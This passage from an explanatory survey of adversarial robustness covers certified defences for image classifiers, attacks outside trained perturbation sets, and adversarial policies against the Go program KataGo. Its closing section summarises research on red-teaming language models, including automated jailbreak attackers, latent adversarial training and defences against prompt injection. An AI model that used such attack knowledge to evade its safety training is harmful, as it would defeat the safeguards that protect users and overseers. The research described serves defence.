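- *DiffSmooth* (2023) attributes the weak results at large radii to the use of standard classifiers, and adds a cheaper second round of smoothing after the denoiser.
- *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that the diffusion model misjudges the noise, which leaves images unlike those the classifier learned from. Training the classifier against these errors raised certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.
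- *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) moves away from using one noise level for every image. This needs a new guarantee, since an attacker might otherwise change the image in order to change the noise level.

Even so, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) notes that smoothing can certify robustness only against small changes and lowers clean accuracy. The denoiser also adds computation. Carlini and colleagues' system for CIFAR-10 processes 825 noisy copies a second on an Nvidia A100, so the 100,000 copies for one certificate take about two minutes.

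### Networks that limit their own sensitivity

Smoothing works because averaging over noise limits how fast the vote can change. As an image moves, Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ for each unit of l2 distance. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) starts at 1.28 and can fall by at most 2 per unit, so the image must move at least 0.64 before Φ⁻¹(p) reaches zero, where p is one half. A network with a known limit on its sensitivity gives the same kind of guarantee without sampling.

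That limit is called a Lipschitz constant. If F(x) is the list of class scores for an image x, then L is a Lipschitz constant for the network when

$$\|F(x)-F(x')\|_2 \;\le\; L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

for every pair of images x and x′. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this turns a margin into a certificate:

$$\text{certified } \ell_2 \text{ radius} = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

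The √2 arises because the margin is the difference between two scores. If the list of scores moves by a distance of 1, the margin shrinks most when the higher score falls and the lower one rises by about 0.71 each, which reduces the margin by √2, or about 1.41. Suppose L is 1, the correct class scores 0.9 and the next class scores 0.2. The margin is 0.7, so no change to the input with an l2 size below 0.49 can alter the answer. If L were 10, the guaranteed radius for the same scores would be only 0.049.

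A large margin therefore guarantees little robustness unless L is small. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a margin of only 0.34, which was enough to certify a radius of 0.24.

#### Layers that preserve distance

Every linear layer has a largest stretch, the greatest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. Multiplying the largest stretches of all the layers gives a valid L for the network, because a ReLU never increases distances. But this product is usually far too large for an ordinary network. Twenty layers that each stretch distances by up to 2 give an L of about a million, even if no single change to the image is stretched by the full factor of 2 in every layer.

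Researchers solve this by building the network from layers that never stretch distances, so the product is 1. They favour orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input and so preserve every distance. A layer that shrank distances would also be safe, but it would shrink the margins too. The earlier layer that turns u and v into (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2 is orthogonal, so the Lipschitz constant is still exactly 1 after 20 such layers, whereas interval bounds became 1,024 times too wide.

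Keeping a layer orthogonal while training changes its weights is difficult. One solution is to train a set of unrestricted numbers θ and convert them into an orthogonal matrix. BRONet, which Bo-Han Lai and others published in 2025, uses

$$W = I - 2\,\theta\,(\theta^{\top}\theta)^{-1}\theta^{\top},$$

where I is the matrix that leaves its input unchanged. This W is a reflection for any suitable θ. If θ is the column (1, 1), for example, W turns the pair (u, v) into (−v, −u), which has the same length. In 2024 Kai Hu and others used a different conversion, based on the Cholesky decomposition of a matrix.

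Both conversions take extra computation. In LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues instead update each orthogonal matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal except for small rounding errors that they correct after every epoch. They also had to replace two standard components. Attention, which vision transformers use to compare patches, has no finite Lipschitz constant. They proved that convolution within a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the picture and perhaps reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

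The network must also learn large margins, since a small L with small margins certifies only tiny radii. With L = 1, certifying a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, requires a margin of 0.2, and the training loss penalises smaller margins. Lai and others' version of the loss gives less weight to images that already have a comfortable margin, so training can concentrate on the rest.

More data helps here too. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million weights without adding data, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. They attribute the drop to robust overfitting. With added training images from a diffusion model, the larger network reached 88.2% clean accuracy and 54.9% certified accuracy.

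It is less clear how much the Lipschitz limit itself reduces accuracy. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* argues that accuracy, robustness and easy certification don't conflict in theory if the classes are far enough apart. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that certain networks with L = 1 can approximate any single-output function with the same limit. They know of no such result for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers with many classes.

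#### Errors in the certificate

A certificate is valid only if the program uses the right value for L. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's largest stretch, approaches the true value from below. Stopping too early therefore gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. If the true value is 1.25 and the estimate is 1, the certified radius is 25% too large.

Brau and colleagues report that researchers found exploitable errors in the published program for GloRo, a well-known Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although many adversarial examples existed within that distance. Rounding can cause similar problems. LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic to save time, so Brau and colleagues warn that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic used throughout the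 system.

### Certified accuracy at stated radii

The table gives results for LipNeXt and for Carlini and colleagues' diffusion denoising. LipNeXt certifies an image with a single run of the network and no sampling error. For denoising, each row uses the best noise level for that radius, and the CIFAR-10 rows use a classifier with some extra training on denoised images.

| Dataset | l2 radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
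|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 (36/255) | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | Denoising | 91.2% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 (108/255) | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Denoising | 91.2% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | Denoising | 81.5% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 (36/255) | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | Denoising | 82.8% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
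| ImageNet | 1.0 | Denoising | 77.1% | 54.3% |

Denoising is well ahead on ImageNet at a radius of 1. It is also ahead on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.42, since a classifier certified on 65.5% of images at 0.5 is certified on at least as many at any smaller radius. Part of this lead comes from the data, because the denoising systems use classifiers trained on much larger image collections. LipNeXt's lead over other Lipschitz networks on ImageNet is small at a radius of 36/255. The networks from 2024 and 2025 had certified accuracies of 38.3% and 40.7% with fewer than 90 million weights, while LipNeXt has 2 billion. At a radius of 1, however, an earlier Lipschitz network reached only 14.2%.

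### Comparison with accuracy under attack

Huang and colleagues note that certified defences often take far more computation to run than adversarially trained networks, or do worse under attack. A fair comparison requires the same distance measure and limit, which few published results share.

At an l2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the denoising system's certified accuracy is 65.5%. At the same limit, Ganz and colleagues' l2-trained ResNet-18 had 60.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and Ilyas and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 70.9% under a different attack. Certified accuracy can therefore be about as high as a modest adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack. But those two networks were trained only on CIFAR-10, without the generated images that the strongest ones use.

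An l-infinity limit of 2/255 is equivalent to an l2 radius of 0.435. The smoothed classifier from Salman and colleagues had 68.2% certified accuracy at that radius and 86.2% clean accuracy. In the tests by Mao and colleagues described earlier, adversarially trained networks had 72.4% accuracy under attack at 2/255 and about 89% clean accuracy. The best certified accuracy for interval-based training was 65.1%, with lower clean accuracy but no sampling error. Salman and colleagues used a much larger network than the seven-layer ones in those tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

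At the standard l-infinity limit of 8/255, smoothing does much worse than the other methods. Salman and colleagues' best certified accuracy was 25% at an l2 radius of 1.75, which is just large enough to cover that limit. Interval-based training reached 35.8%, and the leading adversarially trained network keeps 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. The smoothed classifier may be robust on more than 25% of the images, because the l2 ball also includes many changes that the l-infinity limit forbids.

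## Changes that the training or the guarantee did not cover

Every robustness figure, whether it comes from an attack or a proof, applies to one perturbation set, and a real attacker can make changes outside that set. Adversarial training often gives some protection against those changes too, but the amount varies greatly with the kind of change.

### From l-infinity to l2 changes

Huang and colleagues trained networks only against l-infinity changes, then also tested them using AutoAttack with an l2 limit. For CIFAR-10, the l-infinity limit was 8/255 and the l2 limit was 0.5. For ImageNet, the limits were 4/255 and 2.0. "Aligned" networks use the diffusion model's internal representations during training.

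| Dataset | Network | Accuracy under l-infinity attack (trained) | Accuracy under l2 attack (not trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10, no generated images | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, 20 million generated images | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16, 50 million generated images | 70.69% | 69.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, 50 million generated images, aligned | 72.03% | 73.68% |
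| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B (convolutional), generated images, aligned | 56.42% | 47.64% |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer, generated images, aligned | 55.53% | 55.81% |

The protection carries over well on CIFAR-10, partly because the changes used in training overlap with those tested. An l2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the image is well within the training limit, so only more concentrated changes fall outside it.

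Higher accuracy against the changes used in training does not guarantee higher accuracy against other changes, however. The larger of the last two WideResNets is 3.4 points more accurate under l-infinity attack but half a point less accurate under l2 attack. The two ImageNet networks are within a point of each other against the changes they were trained on but eight points apart against the changes they were not. Transfer from l2 training to l-infinity attack can be much weaker than in the other direction. In the experiments by Ganz and colleagues described earlier, the network trained on l2 changes was about half as accurate under l-infinity attack as the one trained on l-infinity changes.

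### A few pixels, rotations, patches and corruptions

Protection can almost vanish when the new changes are less like those used in training. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network on l-infinity changes of up to 4/255, and it kept 71.0% accuracy against them. They then let the attacker choose, for each image, between an l-infinity change and a change with an l1 size of up to 7.84. The l1 size is the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the colour values, and this limit is enough to move about 16 values by half their range. Accuracy fell to 16.4%. When the attacker could instead choose between an l-infinity change and rotating the picture by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to three pixels, accuracy fell to 8.7%. An ordinary network had 5.9% accuracy against rotations and shifts alone, so l-infinity training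 had hardly helped against them.

A patch is another change that the usual limits leave out. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* cites several physical attacks from earlier research as evidence of a real security problem. They include eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition and patches that make a stop sign register as a speed limit. None of them is a small change to every pixel. On a CIFAR-10 image, a patch of five by five pixels covers about 2% of the picture. If it changes each of its 75 colour values by half the range, its l2 size is about 4.3, nearly nine times the usual limit of 0.5, and its l-infinity size is 16 times the usual 8/255, so a certificate at those limits does not cover it.

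The results for corruptions such as blur and noise are more encouraging. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that l-infinity or l2 training, with a well-chosen limit, is a strong baseline on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test set. This is surprising because the corrupted images are very far from the originals in l-infinity and l2 distance. But these corruptions are not chosen to fool a particular network, so good accuracy on them is not evidence of robustness to an attacker who picks the worst change of some new kind. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) tested eight such attacks and found that l-infinity training failed to generalise to them.

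### Training on several sets at once

The obvious remedy is to train on every kind of change that seems likely. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions. One runs all the attacks on each training image and uses only the most damaging result, while the other trains on all the results. The first version did slightly better against an attacker who can choose:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Attacker chooses l-infinity or l1 | Attacker chooses l-infinity or rotation and shift |
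|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| l1 only | 53.1% | – |
| Rotation and shift only | – | 0.0% |
| Both, using the more damaging change | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Joint training recovers most of the lost accuracy. If resisting both l-infinity and l1 changes had not lowered accuracy, the network could have reached 66.2%, the accuracy of the l1-trained network against l1 changes alone. The computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks. The jointly trained networks also reached 100% accuracy on their training images, which widened the gap between training and test accuracy.

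#### Why one network may be unable to resist both

In some problems, no classifier can resist both l-infinity and l1 changes. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature, usually equal to the label (+1 or −1), and many weak features centred on a small η times the label. An l-infinity change of 2η reverses all the weak features and barely affects the strong one. An l1 change of size 2 can flip the strong feature, but the same change spread evenly over 10,000 weak features would move each by only 0.0002.

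Suppose an attacker reverses the weak features of a +1 input and flips the strong feature of a −1 input. In both cases the strong feature is then usually +1 and the weak features are centred on −η. The two kinds of attacked input have exactly the same distribution, so a classifier that answers correctly on one must be wrong on the other. Its error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh proved a nearly identical result for l-infinity changes and rotations, because a rotation can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. Photographs are evidently a less extreme case, since joint training works fairly well on them.

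#### Masked gradients and blended changes

Joint training did worse on MNIST digits. A network trained against l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks together seemed robust under PGD, but attacks that use no gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%. The network had learned neurons of the form max(0, x − ε). Most pixels in these images are blank, and an l-infinity change of at most ε cannot activate such a neuron from a blank pixel. An l1 or l2 change could raise one pixel far enough, but a gradient-based attack starts where the slope is zero, so the gradient gives it no direction, as in the one-neuron example earlier. Adversarial training usually leaves gradients informative, but here it caused gradient masking.

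An attacker can also mix two kinds of change, for example a half-strength rotation followed by a half-strength l-infinity change. Against a linear classifier, mixing l-infinity and l1 changes gives no advantage, because the mixture lowers the margin by a weighted average of what the two full-strength changes would do, which cannot exceed the larger. The CIFAR-10 network behaved almost this way, and mixing lowered its accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. The argument doesn't cover rotations, because rotating an image does not simply add something to it. Mixing rotations with l-infinity changes lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, although the network had trained on both kinds of change.

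#### Later results

Researchers now usually report union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack on a list. *S2O* (2026) points out that union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack. One of its two settings for CIFAR-10 combines an l-infinity limit of 8/255, an l2 limit of 1.5 and an l1 limit of 12.

Union accuracy is still low on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which uses a network made of several specialised parts, reached 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. In the same tests, the method from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reached 15.2% and 35.8%, three to four points lower.

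Training on a list of attacks also assumes that the defender knows which attacks to include. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied new attacks that appear after a network is in use. Retraining from scratch each time is slow, so they trained for 100 epochs on a known attack and then fine-tuned for 10 epochs as each new one arrived. Without further precautions, fine-tuning on the new attack reduced robustness to the old one.

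Their remedy follows from a bound on how far apart the losses under two attacks, A and B, can be:

$$\text{loss under A} - \text{loss under B} \;\le\; M \times \text{average of } (s_A + s_B) + \text{sampling error}.$$

Here s_A is the furthest that attack A can move the network's list of scores for an image, s_B is the same for attack B, and M is a limit on how fast the loss can change with the scores. Dai and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the distance between the scores for the original and the attacked image. The penalty resembles the second term of TRADES but uses straight-line distance instead of the divergence. On a sequence that included l2 changes, small spatial distortions and shifts in colour, it raised union accuracy by 5.48 points. However, the penalty can directly reduce the term only for a known attack. The term for an attack nobody has yet invented may stay large,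 so the bound gives no advance guarantee against it.

### When the label changes but the answer does not

A perturbation set can also be too large. If it contains changes that turn one object into another, a network that gives the same answer despite all of them will be wrong by human standards. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "invariance adversarial example" for an image changed so that people label it differently but the network's answer stays the same.

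They tested a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST under l-infinity changes of up to 0.4. To attack it, their program took a digit, found the most similar training image of another class after small rotations and shifts, and changed the digit's pixels to match that image as closely as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones.

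At a limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones. The certified network kept the original label on 96% of the program's images, as the proof guaranteed, but agreed with people on only 63% of them. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as a random guess among ten digits would. The proof was correct, but the network's answer should have changed on the images that people relabeled.

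A limit of 0.4 is extreme, and a smaller one would exclude most of these images. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained with limits below 0.1 agreed with people on the altered digits less often than an ordinary network did. Those digits lie far outside the smaller limits, so the networks had become insensitive to changes for which neither the training objective nor a guarantee required them to keep their answers. The number of altered digits was small, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

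#### Why such networks can still score well

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that networks can learn this behaviour because standard datasets are too tidy for it to lower accuracy on ordinary test images. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and changes of up to 0.4 do not easily reverse it. A person would not call something an 8 because of its number of bright pixels. Like the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues, these "overly robust" features predict the label in the dataset but do not match what people look at.

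Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack made such shortcuts less useful, and the networks agreed with people more often. But when the training limit was large, they still did worse than an undefended network.

#### No simple distance has the right shape

For some images, no ε covers every harmless change without also covering one that changes the correct label. Suppose the nearest image that people would label differently is at distance 5 from a photograph, while some harmless alteration of the photograph is at distance 8. A limit of 4 does not cover the harmless alteration, and a limit of 8 also covers the one that changes the label. In an ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an l2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

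A better distance would place each image closer to every image with the same label than to any image with a different label. Anyone who had such a distance could classify any picture by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest, so Tramèr and colleagues prove that building it is as hard as solving the classification problem perfectly.

The problem is smaller at the limits researchers use for photographs. A change of 19 is far larger than the l2 radii of 0.5 to 3 at which smoothing gives certificates for ImageNet. The problem still occurs, though, since AutoAttack at 8/255 makes some CIFAR-10 images invalid, as described earlier.

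### The dispute over norm-bounded guarantees

These results raise the question of whether proofs about l2 or l-infinity changes justify the loss of accuracy. Critics say that the usual sets of allowed changes describe real attackers poorly, because they leave out larger changes that an attacker is free to make and assume control of every pixel, which someone with a sticker does not have. Tramèr and colleagues add that pursuing robustness within such sets "may be inherently futile" as a way to resist arbitrary adversarial examples.

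*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* accepts that practitioners have not widely adopted certified defences, but defends the research on several grounds. Its main argument is that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, because a network that lacks it is relying on something meaningless. The methods also extend to other changes. For example, the rotated copies of a picture do not form an l2 or l-infinity ball, but a verifier can limit the angle of rotation instead.

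The paper's other main argument is that the alternatives are worse. Nobody can write down a general definition of "looks the same to a person" for a program to check. A second neural network could measure similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and a proof that relied on the second network would then be worthless.

The disagreement is clearest in the paper's theorem about certified accuracy. It states that certified accuracy on ordinary data is a lower bound on average accuracy against any attacker who stays within the limit ε. The theorem has two assumptions:

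- Images from different classes are at least 2ε apart.
- The true label of an image stays the same under every change of up to ε.

The handmade digits violate the second assumption, so the theorem does not apply to them, and the two papers do not contradict each other. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the distances Yang and colleagues measured between classes support the first assumption. The invalid images Bartoldson and colleagues found show that the second assumption can still fail for individual images.

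How useful a guarantee is therefore depends on ε. With a small enough ε, the guarantee is sound but covers few attacks, which suits its role as a minimum standard. Raising ε covers more attacks but eventually certifies wrong answers. The critics are right that neither guarantee protects against an attacker who can rotate the picture or attach a patch.

A certificate that a system computes during use has a similar limitation. The paper suggests that a system could reject inputs it cannot certify or pass them to a person. But the certificate covers only small changes to the image the system receives. If someone has already rotated that image and the network misclassifies it, the wrong answer may also be stable under those small changes, in which case the system would certify it.

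### Go programs

Board games have no obvious counterpart to ε, but researchers can still test whether training against known attacks stops new ones. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. The program KataGo plays far better than any person, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described a program that beats it with a strategy called the cyclic attack. KataGo forms a ring of stones, misjudges the danger to it, and loses the whole ring. Amateurs can beat the attacking program, and one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer.

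Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, expected Go to be a favourable case for defence. The programs are extremely strong, each turn allows a limited number of moves, and people can learn to avoid the trap easily. They tested three defences:

- **Known positions.** KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions that arise in the cyclic attack.
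- **Repeated rounds.** The researchers trained an attacker, trained KataGo to beat it, and repeated this nine times.
- **A different network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was at fault.

They then trained new attackers against each defended program. An attacker could query the program's network but had no access to its weights. The search column gives the number of "visits" the defended program made before each move to examine possible continuations. The program plays at a superhuman level with about 64 or more visits.

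| Defence | New attack | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 version) | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Known positions (December 2023) | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions (December 2023) | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions (May 2024) | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
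| Nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | The same attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences stopped new attacks. After KataGo trained on known positions, the original attacker never beat it, and in the repeated rounds it soon won more than 95% of its games against each attacker it had trained on. But changing the shape of the ring, or the stones inside it, often made the attack work again. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, so KataGo had apparently learned the examples but not the general idea of a ring. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions.

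The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won most games against the defended program at 512 visits, but stopped improving at a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits. Still, the attack that succeeded at 512 visits used less than 5% of the computation that went into training the defended program.

Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, because a model can learn to resist any fixed attack with little computation. The main obstacle is finding the attacks, which over the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

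They also had to replace the usual definition of robustness. They asked whether an attacker could make the program commit game-losing blunders that a person would avoid, how much computation it took to train a winning attacker, and whether more search before each move would fix the problem. None of these measures defines a fixed set of inputs for a verifier to check.

### Language models

The choice of perturbation set is even less natural for text. A limit of one changed word is too loose, because it allows someone to add "not" and reverse a sentence's meaning. It is also too strict, because it excludes a French translation that changes every word but keeps the meaning. For a chatbot, there may not even be an original text to stay close to. An attacker who wants a harmful answer can submit any text, and succeeds if the model gives one.

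One way around this is to apply the changes inside the model. A language model first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its layers then compute further lists, called hidden activations. Text changes only in whole steps, but these numbers can change gradually, so an attack like PGD works on them as it does on pixels. If h(x) is the list at some layer and g is the rest of the model, training lowers

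$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,y\big),$$

where y is the answer the model should give, such as a refusal. Researchers call this latent adversarial training when the changes are to hidden activations. Tseng and colleagues suggest it as a faster way to find attacks to train on.

The limit ε is hard to interpret here. Some lists within the limit may not correspond to any possible text, so training may partly teach the model to resist attacks that nobody could carry out. A reworded harmful request may also produce a list far outside the limit, so even a proof covering every list within it would not establish how the model responds to every harmful request.

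Other recent work trains on actual text, using a second language model that learns to write the attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained the two models against each other. This cut the success rates of two existing automated attacks that write readable prompts from 45% to 7% and from 49% to 10%. The success rate of a third attack, which was not the training's main target, fell only from 62% to 25%, and a model trained with an earlier method did slightly better, at 23%. As with images, protection was strongest against the kind of attack the training concentrated on.

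*GPT-Red* (2026) used a similar contest to defend against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task. The defender's robustness rose fairly steadily on tests not used in training. But the attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, which limits what a defender can learn from them. Training each attacker against several defenders made its attacks more varied.
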